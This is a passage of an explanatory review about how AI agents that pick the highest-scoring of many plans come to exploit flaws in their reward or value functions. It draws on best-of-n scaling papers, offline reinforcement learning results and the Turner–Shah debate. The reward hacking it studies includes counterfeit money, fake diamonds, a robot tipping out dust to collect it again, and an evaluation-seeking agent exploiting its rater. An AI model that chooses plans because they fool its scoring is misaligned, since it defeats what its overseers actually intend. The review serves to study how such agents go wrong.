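*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyzes good and bad candidates separately instead of using a single error distribution. It covers problems whose answers are either correct or incorrect. If a language model gets a share p of its answers right, a batch of n contains about np correct answers and n(1 − p) incorrect ones. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer scores above the highest-scoring incorrect one.

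With two candidates, comparison helps if a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. With very many candidates, only the upper tails of the two score distributions matter, because the highest correct and incorrect scores both lie there. Comparison can help or hurt in each of these two cases, which gives four phases. The table also gives the condition for each phase when both sets of scores are normally distributed.

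| From one candidate to two | With unlimited candidates | Typical pattern | Condition for normal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises | Approaches 100% | Steady improvement | Correct answers have the higher mean and the wider spread |
| Accuracy falls | Approaches 100% | Falls, then recovers | Correct answers have the lower mean and the wider spread |
| Accuracy rises | Approaches 0% | Rises, then falls | Correct answers have the higher mean and the narrower spread |
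| Accuracy falls | Approaches 0% | Steady decline | Correct answers have the lower mean and the narrower spread |

If the spreads are equal, the top-scoring candidate will almost always come from the group with the higher mean once there are enough candidates. Accuracy can also settle between 0 and 100 per cent when the two tails are closely matched, but with normal scores this happens only if the two distributions are identical.

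Spread decides the long run because the highest of m normal scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln m), where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. The mean gives one group a fixed lead, while the advantage of a wider spread keeps growing with the number of draws. Write μ_c and σ_c for correct answers and μ_w and σ_w for incorrect ones. In the rise-and-fall phase, the incorrect answers catch up at about

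n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

Suppose half the answers are correct. Correct answers' scores have mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and incorrect answers' scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 2. An agent that takes its first answer is right 50 per cent of the time. By direct calculation, an agent that takes the highest-scoring answer is right 71 per cent of the time with two candidates, 87 per cent with ten, 78 per cent with a hundred and 51 per cent with a thousand. The formula puts n* at 90. Accuracy peaks at around ten candidates, well below n*, which Yano and colleagues describe as a rough crossover point and not the exact best n.

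The analysis also shows that comparing more candidates keeps helping with heavy-tailed scores if correct answers have the heavier upper tail, because a very high score then probably belongs to a correct answer. Even so, the gains come slowly. With normal scores and an imperfect reward model, the chance of failure shrinks only as a power of n, the number of candidates, whereas with a perfect selector it shrinks exponentially.

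To test the theory, the researchers first simulated normally distributed scores, and all four patterns appeared under the predicted conditions. They then used reward models to score a public collection of answers to mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 answers per problem and 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. For each n, they drew n answers at random 1,000 times.

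In 71 per cent of the tabulated cases, correct answers scored higher on average but incorrect answers had a wider spread of scores, which is the condition for the rise-and-fall pattern. Yet for the four reward models with full figures, overall accuracy was still rising at 8,192 candidates. With one of them, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 33 per cent at 32 candidates to 39 per cent at 8,192. On the subset of problems reported to show reward hacking, the paper's term for the rise-and-fall pattern, accuracy with the same model dropped from 16 to 5 per cent.

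These results are compatible, because the turning point can be at a very large number of candidates. A lead of 4.5 in the mean with a difference of 1 in the standard deviations puts n* at about 25,000. The scores also weren't exactly normal. For one reward model on one set of mathematics answers, a normal distribution passed a test of fit to the correct answers' scores on 47 per cent of problems, while a skewed distribution passed on 81 per cent. So the experiments support the idea that the tails decide the outcome, but the normal condition alone is a poor guide to whether a given number of candidates is too many. More candidates also led to more wrong answers on one group of problems, which a developer who looked only at the rising overall accuracy would have missed.

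### The dispute over whether best-of-n is optimal

Even if adding candidates eventually does harm, an agent could stop at the number that works best. Two papers disagree about whether this makes the best possible use of a flawed score.

The earlier paper, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025), measures the score's error by ε², the average squared error over the generator's ordinary output. It measures success by average true value, and compares the agent with a target, meaning some better way of choosing plans. It also uses a number C to measure coverage, which is how readily the generator produces the target's plans. C is the target's probability of choosing a plan divided by the generator's probability of producing it, averaged over the plans the target chooses. If the target always chooses one plan that the generator produces once in fifty tries, C is 50.

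They proved that the best-of-n agent falls short of the target by at most roughly

C/n + √(nε²)

if constants, logarithms and the scale of the rewards are left out, and n is large enough compared with C. The first term is the risk that no plan as good as the target's turns up, which shrinks as n grows. The second is the cost of trusting the score. Best-of-n can multiply any plan's probability by at most n, so the average squared error over the chosen plans is at most nε², and the average error at most the square root of that.

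At the best n, the upper bound on the shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues showed that in some cases best-of-n can do no better than this, whatever n is. They also constructed a more careful choice rule that achieves a shortfall proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, which is ten times as large.

Best-of-n comes close to the optimum under the stricter coverage assumption that no plan's probability under the target is more than a moderate multiple of its probability under the generator. This is expected to be much harder to satisfy than the assumption that the multiple is moderate on average.

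Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, replied with different measures. They measure error as the share of random pairs of answers that the score puts in the wrong order, counting a tie as half a mistake. They measure success by the win rate, which is how often the chosen answer is truly better than a fresh one from the generator. They measure coverage by how much of the target's probability lies above a cap, set for each answer at M times its probability under the generator. With these measures, no other way of choosing among the generator's answers can improve on best-of-n at the best n by more than a logarithmic factor.

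| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the score | Average squared error | Share of pairs in the wrong order |
| Coverage | Average ratio of the target's probability to the generator's | Target probability above M times the generator's |
| Success | Average true value | How often the choice beats a fresh answer |
| Best-of-n at the best n | Can fall well short of the optimum | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
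| Too many candidates | Do harm | Do harm |

Sriraman and Block explain why both results can be true. The cases in which best-of-n does badly on average true value involve a small set of rare answers that are scored wrongly and have a lot of reward at stake. These answers hardly affect a win rate, which counts a narrow loss and a catastrophic one equally.

In the earlier example, where 1 per cent of plans are overrated, the best number of candidates by average true value is five if an overrated plan causes a loss of 10, and one if it causes a loss of 100. By win rate, however, the best number is nine or ten in both cases, and the agent's chosen plan beats a fresh one 82 per cent of the time.

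Sriraman and Block make a good case for the win rate when a reward model judges conversation or creative writing. People train such models on comparisons between pairs of answers, and nobody observes a true reward on a numerical scale. Multiplying every score by ten also changes the squared error but not best-of-n's choice. They add that in the 2025 paper's experiments, a well-tuned best-of-n mostly did better than the more elaborate rule, or needed fewer samples to do as well. But for an agent whose plans could do serious damage, the size of a loss matters, so average true value is the better measure. When answers are simply right or wrong, the two measures are equivalent and the two papers agree.

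### Choosing the number of candidates

To choose n well, an agent would need to know how common overrated plans are among the very highest scores, how much harm they do, and how quickly its best sound plans improve as it searches. Average squared error and pairwise accuracy describe ordinary plans, so they are of little use for estimating these three things. In the example where 1 per cent of plans are overrated, pairwise accuracy is the same whether the loss is 10 or 100.

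Small mistakes in estimating the tails cause large mistakes in n*. In the example where n* was 90, the two standard deviations differed by 1. If the agent estimated the difference as 0.8, it would calculate an n* of about 1,100, and if it estimated 1.2, it would calculate about 23. The right n* also varies between situations. Huang and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to know the number of candidates at which harm begins, especially for an individual prompt.

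Developers would need to check a large random sample of plans to show that an agent comparing many candidates is unlikely to choose a badly overrated one. Suppose they check the true value of 300 plans and find none that is badly overrated. The real rate could still be 1 per cent, because 300 clean results would then happen about one time in twenty. In general, m clean checks rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about 3/m. A best-of-n agent could therefore still choose an overrated plan with a probability of up to about 3n/m. To get that below 1 per cent for an agent that compares a hundred candidates, developers would need about 30,000 clean checks, each requiring a judgement of the plan's true value.

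Scores are easier to collect than true values, but a sample of them can also miss rare, extreme errors. Kwa and colleagues used one reward model to score 16,000 responses from a language model, and the scores looked approximately normal. If a score behaved normally except for an error of 20 on one response in 100,000, a sample of 16,000 would contain no such response 85 per cent of the time, and its scores would look just as normal. An agent that compared 100,000 responses would encounter at least one such response 63 per cent of the time, and would choose it.

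Because random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, Kwa and colleagues also searched for text that this reward model scored highly. The text they found was extremely unlikely under the language model but did not score especially high, which also suggested a thin tail. They could not rule out that a stronger search would find much higher scores, because there were more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. An agent that searches harder than its testers did will therefore choose among plans that nobody has checked.

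## Where the candidate plans come from

If an agent's generator never produces a plan that the value function badly overrates, the agent can't choose one, however many plans it compares. The optimist in the counterfeit-money exchange expected training to result in a generator that almost never produces such plans.

### The argument for a trained generator

The optimist's argument has four steps:

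1. During training, the agent earned its reward by carrying out honest plans.
2. The generator therefore learned to produce plans like those.
3. The value function learned from the same plans, so it scores plans of that kind accurately.
4. When the agent compares a few plans from this generator, it will seldom come across one that the value function badly overrates.

The argument gets stronger as the generator improves, because an agent whose first ideas are good needs to compare fewer of them.

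This argument relies on how many agents learn. Training makes an agent repeat what earned a reward, but doesn't make it do everything that would have earned one. A dog that gets a biscuit for sitting will sit more often, but it won't learn to open the biscuit tin, which would get it far more biscuits, unless it happens to open the tin once. In the same way, the optimist argued, a value function might give some dishonest plan a very high score without making the generator any more likely to suggest it.

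This assumes that training never rewarded an overrated plan, but a misspecified reward can do that. If the dust-collecting robot once tips its bag onto the carpet by accident and picks up the dust again, its reward goes up. The generator then learns to suggest tipping out the bag, so it has the same flaw as the reward.

A generator trained to imitate recordings of people cleaning would avoid this problem, because it would learn nothing from the reward and people seldom empty vacuum cleaners onto carpets. The argument is therefore much more convincing for a generator that imitates people than for one trained on the same reward as the value function.

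### The bet about faces

The optimist offered an analogy. Suppose a program scores how much a picture looks like a face, but certain meaningless patterns score higher than any real face. Searching every possible picture for the highest score would turn up one of these patterns. Suppose instead that someone generates 10,000 pictures with a neural network trained to imitate photographs of faces, and keeps the five with the highest scores. The optimist bet that those five would still show faces, because the network turns almost any random input into a natural-looking picture.

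The pessimist expected the same result, but attributed it to weak selection. Taking the best of 10,000 pictures supplies only about 13.3 bits of selection (log₂ 10,000), while specifying one particular 100-by-100-pixel black-and-white picture takes 10,000 bits. If getting a misleading picture out of the network takes b bits of selection, a person can safely use slightly fewer than b bits to look for a good one. The pessimist conceded that b might be so large that this limit hardly matters in practice. But an agent that plans in stages can select again at each stage. Ten rounds of best-of-10,000, each building on the one before, supply about 133 bits.

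The optimist didn't run the experiment. Its result would depend on how often the network produces a misleading picture, one that isn't a face but outscores every real face. Suppose one picture in 10,000 is misleading. In batches of 10,000, at least three of the top five pictures would still be faces 92 per cent of the time, so the optimist would seem to be mostly right. But the top-scoring picture would be misleading in 63 per cent of batches, and a best-of-n agent acts on its top-scoring plan. To lower that figure to 1 per cent, the network would have to produce a misleading picture only once in a million tries.

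Generating faces is also an easy case, because the network only has to produce ones like those in its training data. People want planning agents to handle situations that didn't come up in training.

### Plans unlike those in training

The pessimist mainly replied that a generator able to produce useful new plans can also produce bad ones, as in the example of the printing shop and the forged banknotes. The optimist expected these bad plans to be rare among the ones the agent considers.

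They had argued about this earlier in the thread using a hypothetical agent trained to make diamonds. Its value function gives the same score to "liemonds", fakes that look like diamonds and are much easier to make in bulk. The pessimist expected the agent to discover that it could score far more by making liemonds. The optimist pointed out that making liemonds takes a different process from making diamonds. An agent that studies geology and asks jewellers about diamonds will learn a lot about making diamonds but very little about making liemonds, and it won't make them by accident.

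The pessimist compared the agent's search to looking for needles in a haystack, where the needles are plans that lead to liemonds. Training might remove nearly all the needles, but a strong search would find one of the rest. Suppose there are a million possible plans and 1,000 of them are needles. An agent that considers 1,000 random plans has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one needle. If training removes all but five needles, the chance falls to 0.5 per cent. But an agent that considers 200,000 random plans has a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five.

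A trained agent doesn't search for plans at random. As an agent trained to collect diamonds finds more real ones, it looks more often in the places where it found them, so a growing share of the plans it considers would yield real diamonds. Plans that merely fool its evaluation become rarer, but they can still appear. If one in 100,000 generated plans is of this kind, an agent that compares a few plans may be quite safe, while one that compares a million almost certainly isn't.

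New surroundings can also make a familiar plan bad. Suppose that in training every supplier sold real diamonds, and the agent learned to buy from the cheapest. After deployment, it finds a cheaper supplier who sells liemonds. Its generator produces the plan of buying from the cheapest supplier, just as it did in training, and the value function gives the plan a high score. The agent can make this mistake even if it considers only one candidate plan.

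The pessimist also argued that if only one kind of liemond was possible in training, the trainers would probably have noticed it and corrected the value function. A second kind, possible only in the agent's new surroundings, could still fool the value function. The optimist considered this an ordinary failure to generalize and saw no reason why the agent would look for the second kind. The optimist also expected a useful agent to keep learning after release, which would help if someone noticed the liemonds and told the agent about them.

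### Rohin Shah's four reasons

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, discussed a similar proposal in an online comment. Under that proposal, a realistic agent generates only two or three plans and chooses among those, so it never runs the huge search that would find flaws in its value function. Shah thought that a small number of plans doesn't by itself make an agent safe. The plans presumably aren't random, so it matters how the agent came up with them.

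Most of the selection can happen before the agent compares any plans. Choosing the best of three plans supplies at most 1.6 bits of selection, whereas training that makes the generator a million times more likely to produce a certain kind of plan supplies about 20 bits. Similarly, a chess grandmaster may seriously consider only two or three moves because years of practice have already ruled out the rest.

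Shah then considered four reasons why choosing among two or three plans might be safe, and had an objection to each.

The agent could consider only plans very similar to ones that people or AI systems have already tried, so that there is evidence of how they turn out. Shah thought this would make systems meaningfully safer in the medium term. But he expected that people would eventually want very novel plans, and the original problem would then return. For example, a hospital might be content with an agent that schedules operations much as its staff always have, but curing a disease that has no cure would require a new treatment.

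The agent might instead choose from a safe subset of plans. Shah accepted that this could work in theory, but asked what the subset was and why the agent's plans would come from it. In effect, the optimist answers that the subset is plans like those that earned a reward, and that training keeps the generator producing them. Whether those plans are safe then depends on how well the reward was specified.

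Training might also have given the agent good values, which then guide its choice of plans. Shah objected that nobody has explained how to instil the right values reliably, and that the agent could end up with subtly wrong ones. For example, trainers might reward a plan that produced pictures of diamonds because they mistook the pictures for real diamonds. The agent would then learn to favour plans that produce pictures. Shah worried that an agent with the wrong aim will pursue it with all its ability, though he didn't claim that an agent's values have to be perfect.

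Finally, choosing among two or three plans may be too weak a form of selection to strongly favour anything, including errors. Shah replied that this seems to assume the agent isn't very capable. If an AI system can do difficult things well, its plans must have been strongly selected, whether in training or afterwards. He considered not building such capable systems a plausible approach to safety, but that differs from building them and limiting how many plans they compare.

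Of the four sources, past experience has the most practical support, because robotics researchers have built agents that choose only among actions like those in the agents' records.

### Generators that learn the score's flaws

Many systems train the generator, called the actor, to produce plans that the value function, called the critic, scores highly. The pessimist expected the actor to learn the critic's mistakes. If the critic overrates blue diamonds, for instance, training will push the actor especially hard towards plans that obtain them. An agent like this might start painting its diamonds if it found a bucket of blue paint.

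The optimist replied that the generator could learn only from what happened in training. If the agent never made counterfeit money, the generator never got feedback on counterfeiting from the value function, so it could not learn that counterfeiting scores well.

Whether this is right depends on the training method. In a simple policy-gradient method, the agent carries out an action, and training makes that action more likely if the result was good. The generator learns nothing directly about actions the agent never took, just as the optimist said. But deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a well-known actor-critic method, works differently. For each situation s in its records, the generator proposes an action π(s), and the value function gives it a score Q(s, π(s)). Training then adjusts the generator to increase the total of

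Q(s, π(s))

over those situations. Nobody has to carry out the proposed action. If the value function wrongly gives an untried action a high score, the generator can learn to propose it.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) showed this happening in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They trained DDPG on a million recorded steps of an expert agent controlling a simulated one-legged hopping robot. The new agent learned only from this recording and couldn't try actions out for itself. It soon began choosing actions the expert wouldn't have taken, because the value function overrated them. The value function's scores grew wildly, and the agent failed to learn the task.

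In another test, two DDPG agents learned from identical records, but only one had collected them by acting. The other did much worse in every trial because it couldn't test which actions it had overrated.

*EMaQ* (Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu, 2020) describes how these errors can build up. When the value function overrates an unfamiliar action, the generator learns to propose it more often. The value function's long-term estimates depend on the agent's expected next actions, so the overrated action also inflates the estimates for earlier steps. The generator then learns from those inflated estimates.

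Letting the agent act would break this loop if its reward were right. The pessimist suspected that the generator might still have a habit of looking for plans that exploit flaws. Each time the agent finds such a plan, the high score strengthens the habit. When people then mark the result as bad, training corrects the value function but may leave the habit unchanged. The optimist thought the habit would fade anyway, because training would keep strengthening the habits that led to real success. Neither had evidence, and the answer probably depends on how training divides its corrections between the generator and the value function.

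Training a generator on the score also reduces the benefit of the final comparison. *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance* (2026) examined the actions that such a generator proposed for a simulated running robot at different stages of training. As training continued, the candidates and their scores became more alike, until picking the best one was hardly better than picking one at random. The value function would already have shaped every candidate, but a developer who saw almost no benefit from comparing them might conclude that it had little influence.

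### Choosing among actions sampled from past behaviour

To avoid this problem, developers can train the generator only to imitate past behaviour, and use the value function only to choose among its suggestions. Fujimoto and colleagues built such an agent, called BCQ, which learns from a fixed set of records (offline reinforcement learning). In each situation, a neural network trained to imitate the records proposes n actions. A second network adjusts each action slightly to raise its score, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. BCQ copies the behaviour in its records when n is one and no adjustment is allowed, and searches all possible actions for the highest score when both n and the adjustment are unlimited.

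On every task, BCQ did at least as well as the agent that had collected the records. It also did better than the other methods on every task except the one with expert records, where simply imitating the expert worked better than using a flawed value function to compare several actions, and better than every other method.

Fujimoto and colleagues also proved a version of the optimist's claim that values are accurate for familiar plans. If the same action in the same situation always has the same result, an agent that keeps to the actions and situations in its records can calculate exactly how much reward it will get. If it strays from the records, its calculation will be wrong for some reward functions.

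The theorem holds for every reward, including a misspecified one. In the terms of the first section, it makes the estimation error S(p) − R(p) zero but does not change the misspecification R(p) − T(p). If the records include a robot tipping out its bag and picking up the dust again, the agent will calculate the reward for this exactly and choose to do it. Keeping to past behaviour protects against a misspecified reward only if that behaviour was good.

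The experiments in the rest of this section are almost entirely about estimation error, because the researchers judge their agents by the reward or goal they actually want. The experiments test whether an imitating generator can keep an agent from choosing plans that its value function misjudges.

Ghasemipour and colleagues simplified BCQ by removing the adjustment. Their agent, EMaQ, samples N actions from a model of past behaviour and takes the one with the highest score. They proved that if the scores are exactly right, a larger N never makes the agent worse. They tested seven values of N, from 5 to 400, on public records from simulated robots.

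The results varied with the records. On some sets, the agent kept improving as N increased. On records that mixed the behaviour of a half-trained agent with that of a fully trained one, it did well with a small N and tended to get worse as N grew. On others the results were erratic. (EMaQ also uses N when it trains its value function, so these results don't isolate the effect of comparing more actions at the moment of choice.)

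A small N often brought a large improvement. In one test with a simulated running robot, a generator trained on random movements had a return of about 0 by itself. Choosing the best of five actions at each step raised the return to about 2,000. Most of the generated actions were poor, but the value function was accurate enough to identify the better ones.

Ghasemipour and colleagues also tried EMaQ with the kind of generator BCQ uses. When the agent took the first action proposed, it did almost equally well with either generator. When it chose among several actions, it did much worse with the BCQ-style generator, and increasing the number of actions never improved its results steadily. A developer who tested only the first proposals would have missed this difference.

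*IDQL* (2023) gives clearer evidence that the effect of a larger N depends on the generator. The method trains its value function separately from the generator, so changing the generator doesn't change how the agent scores actions. With a simple neural network as the generator, the agent got worse as N increased, especially on maze tasks. With a better-suited network, increasing N improved results on walking and running tasks and made little difference in the mazes.

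A simpler test suggested why. The researchers trained both kinds of network to imitate points scattered in various shapes on a plane. The simple network produced many points well outside the shapes, and the better network produced far fewer. For a robot, these outliers would be actions unlike any in the records, and the value function may mistakenly give some of them very high scores. The better network's results therefore fit the optimist's argument, and the simple network's results fit the pessimist's point about the few bad plans that remain.

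*Value Flows* (2025) still chooses actions this way and treats the choice as an implicit limit on KL divergence from past behaviour. The choice does limit divergence, but Kwa and colleagues proved that a small divergence guarantees little when scores are heavy-tailed.

### Familiar and unfamiliar actions

Singh (2026), in *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering*, tested what happens when the generator does propose many unfamiliar actions. An agent on a flat surface had to choose the move that would bring it closest to a goal, so the true value of every move was known exactly. The value functions learned only from short moves. The agent then chose among 256 candidates, and on average 71 per cent of them were longer than any move in the training data. The best move was always a short, familiar one.

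One value function learned to estimate how good each move was. The other three were contrastive, meaning they learned to distinguish goals a move might lead to from unrelated goals. Of these three, one could give scores of any size, one had a limit on its scores, and one had the same limit but also received some training on values.

| How the agent chose | Average shortfall from the best candidate | Choices outside the data |
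|---|---|---|
| Value-trained function | 0.08 | 1% |
| Contrastive, limited scores | 0.64 | 60% |
| Contrastive, limited scores and some value training | 0.86 | 78% |
| Contrastive, unlimited scores | 0.98 | 94% |
| At random | 0.57 | 71% |

An agent with any of the contrastive functions did worse on average than one that picked at random, although the results for the function with limited scores varied a lot between training runs. With more candidates, these agents chose moves with higher scores and lower true values. The agent with the value-trained function almost always chose a familiar move, and its choices were close to the best available. So an agent can be safe when its generator produces mostly unfamiliar plans, if its value function doesn't overrate them.

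Singh's next experiment used a simulated maze and drew candidates from a model of past behaviour, which should suit the optimist's argument better. The agent chose among 64 actions in each situation, and Singh rated its choices with a separate group of value functions. On a scale where 0 matches that group's own choice and 1 matches the average candidate, the value-trained function scored 0.04. The contrastive function with limited scores got 1.15, which is worse than picking at random, and the other two got 0.66 and 0.76. So drawing candidates from a model of past behaviour doesn't guarantee that the value function can rank them.

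This comparison probably favours the value-trained function, because the judges were trained in a similar way. The choices also made little practical difference. When the simulated agent carried out one chosen action and then continued the same way each time, choosing with the value-trained function improved the agent's return by only 0.012 over choosing a random candidate, and choosing with the contrastive function with unlimited scores improved it by 0.007.

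### Results from newer agents

*Adjoint Guidance Flow* (2026) tested MolmoAct2, a trained robot-control model, on four groups of simulated tasks. The agent sampled N actions from the model and took the one with the highest score. As N increased, the chosen action's score rose further above the average candidate's, but the robot's success rate collapsed. On every task where the robot succeeded at all, sampling four candidates gave the best result, with one tie.

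All the candidates came from a trained generator, yet evaluating more than four of them made results worse, so the optimist would have lost the equivalent of the bet about faces. The researchers checked that they hadn't reversed the ranking and that the candidates were independent samples. They concluded that the agent was picking rare actions with mistakenly high scores. The same value function was useful for making small corrections to what the model was already going to do.

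Other recent results are milder. *ACSAC* (2026) compared two, four, six and eight candidates on simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves cubes. Four worked best on the three-cube tasks. *ACSAC* suggests that two may leave out good actions, while six or eight give the agent more chances to pick an overrated one.

*Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested up to 100 candidates on a simulated driving task. The average reward was 0.49 with one candidate, 0.50 with ten, 0.52 with thirty, 0.50 with fifty and 0.48 with a hundred. The researchers describe this as a rise followed by a fall, but the results for each number of candidates varied by 0.02 to 0.04, so the differences could easily be due to chance, and the number of candidates may hardly matter for this agent.

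Asking for more candidates can also change what the generator produces. *Best-of-Q* (2026) studied agents in which a vision-language model proposes several actions and a value function picks one. When the value function was trained on sets of three candidates, the agent succeeded 55.7 per cent of the time choosing among three, and less often choosing among five or eight. When the value function was trained on sets of five, the agent did best choosing among five, at 53.4 per cent.

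The researchers give two explanations. When the model has to propose more actions than it did in training, some of them are unlike anything the value function has learned to score. The model also tends to fill the longer list with actions such as refreshing or restarting, which add few real options. Best-of-n formulas assume that every candidate is a fresh draw from the same generator, so they don't describe this agent. Its developers can't predict its performance with eight candidates from its performance with three, even if they know how accurately it scored those three.

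## Whether an agent that thinks about its own planning avoids plans that fool it

So far, an agent's design or its developers have determined how many plans it compares. A reflective agent decides this for itself, along with what to think about and where to look for plans. It could notice that a certain kind of search tends to produce misleading plans, and avoid running it. People do something similar when they avoid shopping for food while hungry.

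Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in several 2022 essays that capable agents will generally want to avoid plans that fool them. If he is right, a flaw in the value function matters less than the worked examples suggest, because the agent will try to keep its search away from plans that exploit the flaw. Shah and Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied that an agent can avoid only what it regards as a mistake.

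### Two children

Turner imagines a mother whose child has been misbehaving at school. She can make him want to do whatever she would rate as hard work, which makes him an evaluation-seeking agent, or make him want to work hard, which makes him a value-driven agent.

At first the two children behave alike. The evaluation-seeking child plans his day by imagining how his mother would rate each plan. As he comes to understand her better, he notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and that plans which keep him near the gym get slightly higher ratings, so he works a little less and spends more time there. Years later, when he is far cleverer, he searches his mental model of her for weaknesses. He finds that if he draws a particular meaningless scribble on the blackboard and tilts his head, the imagined mother gives a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. He draws the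 scribble, but the value-driven child doesn't, because drawing it isn't work.

The difference lies in the trained agent's goals, which the training method doesn't determine. A robot rewarded for touching diamonds may learn to seek diamonds without seeking the reward.

Using ratings to choose a plan doesn't make an agent evaluation-seeking either. Turner says that if he thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds the most fun, he isn't trying to maximize fun-ratings. He would be if his only goal were to find the plan he would rate as the most fun. In that case, he might do well to hypnotize himself into finding every plan delightful.

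Both kinds of agent can therefore choose the highest-scoring of five plans. But if offered the highest-scoring of all possible plans, the evaluation-seeking agent would accept it unseen. Turner would be curious about that plan but would have no strong wish to carry it out, because he used the score only to guess which day would be fun.

### The argument that reflection protects an agent

Turner's argument has three steps.

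First, an agent's values influence what it thinks about later. Turner describes the value-driven child arriving at school, where his friends are discussing a video game. The child predicts that if he stays, he will daydream about the game during mathematics. Because he wants to work hard, he asks one friend about a homework problem and walks away from the others.

Second, the agent can predict where a line of thought will lead. Suppose an agent that values diamonds could either improve its methods of making them or explore plans that involve simulating hostile superintelligent minds. Some of those minds would persuade it that simulating them produces many diamonds. The agent can foresee that it would be deceived and end up with few diamonds.

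Third, the agent therefore chooses to work on its methods. It may still misjudge some of the plans it considers, but it isn't looking for plans it will misjudge.

Turner thinks the optimizer's curse comes in degrees, and he doesn't claim that an agent can escape it altogether. He gives the example of choosing among three research directions for the next month. If he is grumpy when he considers the second one, he may reject it even though it was the best. That would be a mistake, but he doesn't expect it to kill him. In the earlier model with moderate errors, where the errors are 0.3 times as spread out as the true values, the best-scoring of three directions is worth 0.81 on average, compared with 0.85 for a perfect choice.

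Turner is much more worried about an agent that searches every possible sequence of actions. If its value function counts the diamonds that will exist in a hundred years, the highest score might go to a plan that produces a temporary heap of diamonds on the right day. He accepts that looking at one more plan is sensible in everyday life. But he thinks the advice fails when an agent can do almost anything over a long period, because some possible plans will then get undeservedly high scores from almost any value function people can write.

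Many proposals for safe AI rely on robust grading, a way of scoring plans that no plan can fool. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner argues that this is extremely hard to achieve. He also considers it unnecessary, because the scores need to be good only for the plans the agent chooses to consider.

### Turner's draft of a planner

Turner sketched such an agent in pseudocode and warned that the sketch left a lot out. The agent starts with a plan to do nothing, predicts the consequences, and scores them according to its desire for diamonds. A generative model then suggests five changes to the plan. According to the comments in the code, the agent takes the first change that raises the score, generates more changes to the improved plan, and repeats this until it finds no improvement. It then carries out the plan.

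The code does something different because, when it tests a change, it predicts the consequences of the old plan instead of the new one. The score therefore never rises, so the agent rejects every change and carries out the plan to do nothing. The code also has a second bug. After an improvement, it moves on to the next of the same five changes instead of asking for new ones. Both bugs are easy to fix, and Turner's argument doesn't depend on them.

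The repaired program is a first-acceptable agent that raises its threshold each time it improves its plan. It stops when five changes in a row fail to raise the score. If half of all possible changes are improvements, a batch of five will all fail only 3 per cent of the time, but if one in ten is an improvement, they will all fail 59 per cent of the time. The agent will therefore usually stop once improvements become uncommon, long before it has tried every possible change.

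A short search is safer than a long one because, as with best-of-n, the risk grows with every change the agent examines. The acceptance rule gives no further protection. A change that the value function badly overrates looks like an improvement, so the agent accepts it immediately. The agent is then unlikely to undo it, because any replacement would have to score higher still.

In Turner's proposal, a plan can include further planning. For instance, the agent might consider a plan to look for better ways of synthesizing diamonds, and it would score that plan by the number of diamonds it expected to result. Nothing in the code checks whether the search itself is likely to mislead the agent, so the protection depends on how well the agent predicts the results of its own searches.

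Shah described the program as a planner that suggests plans and an evaluator that predicts and scores their consequences. He thought anything that would make this program safer would also make an evaluation-seeking agent safer. Turner answered that he did not consider this kind of evaluation-seeking obviously doomed, if Shah counted the program as evaluation-seeking. They were partly disagreeing about which designs count as evaluation-seeking.

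### Agents that don't choose how to search

The first step of the argument, that values influence what the agent thinks about, isn't true of every planning agent. The optimist in the counterfeit-money exchange, who drew on Turner's essays, said that people ask themselves how to get to the bar or earn a promotion, not how to maximize their value function, and that they sometimes reject the answer because it is too extreme.

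The pessimist replied with a design that has no such freedom. It considers possible histories of the world, including its own action, and draws one history h with probability

P(h) = exp(S(h)/τ) / Σ exp(S(h′)/τ)

where S(h) is the score of the history, τ is a small positive number and the sum runs over all the histories. The agent then takes the action that occurs in the history it drew. If τ is 1, a history that scores 20 is about 22,000 times as likely as one that scores 10. If the first contains forged money and the second real money, the agent will nearly always draw the first, unless honest histories are thousands of times more numerous.

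The optimist agreed that this agent would need a value function that no plan could fool, but did not expect anyone to build a competent agent this way, because there are far too many histories to score. The pessimist answered that some world models allow the calculation without listing every history. The optimist also accepted that an agent that runs a tree search and takes the highest-scoring action is optimizing for its value function. Such agents already exist, as the first section described, and Turner's argument doesn't apply to them unless something else in the agent decides when and how to run the search.

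### Mistakes about one's own mistakes

The second step requires the agent to know which searches would mislead it. One of Turner's correspondents suggested how the value-driven child could get this wrong. The child reads some popular neuroscience, concludes that brain surgery would make him more hard-working, and asks a friend to operate. Turner agreed that this could happen, but said the child wouldn't be trying to make such a mistake.

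An agent can also be wrong about how often it makes mistakes. In the earlier example, the value function overrates 1 per cent of plans, and each of these causes a loss of 10. Suppose the agent wants to avoid these plans because it would recognize the loss afterwards, and it can choose how many plans to compare. If it knows the true rate, it will compare five and average 0.62. If it thinks the rate is 0.1 per cent, it will compare about 35 and expect to average 1.69, but its actual average will be about −1.5. An agent that took its first plan would average −0.1. An overconfident reflective agent can therefore do worse than one that never compares plans.

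Turner addressed a related worry that an agent in effect considers more options as it becomes more intelligent, which could bring back the optimizer's curse at full strength. He replied that an agent that cares about diamonds would not want to become smarter in a way it expected would delude it. Shah doubted that intelligence guarantees this much caution. He thought that if people could edit their own brains, several would not be careful enough to avoid destroying themselves.

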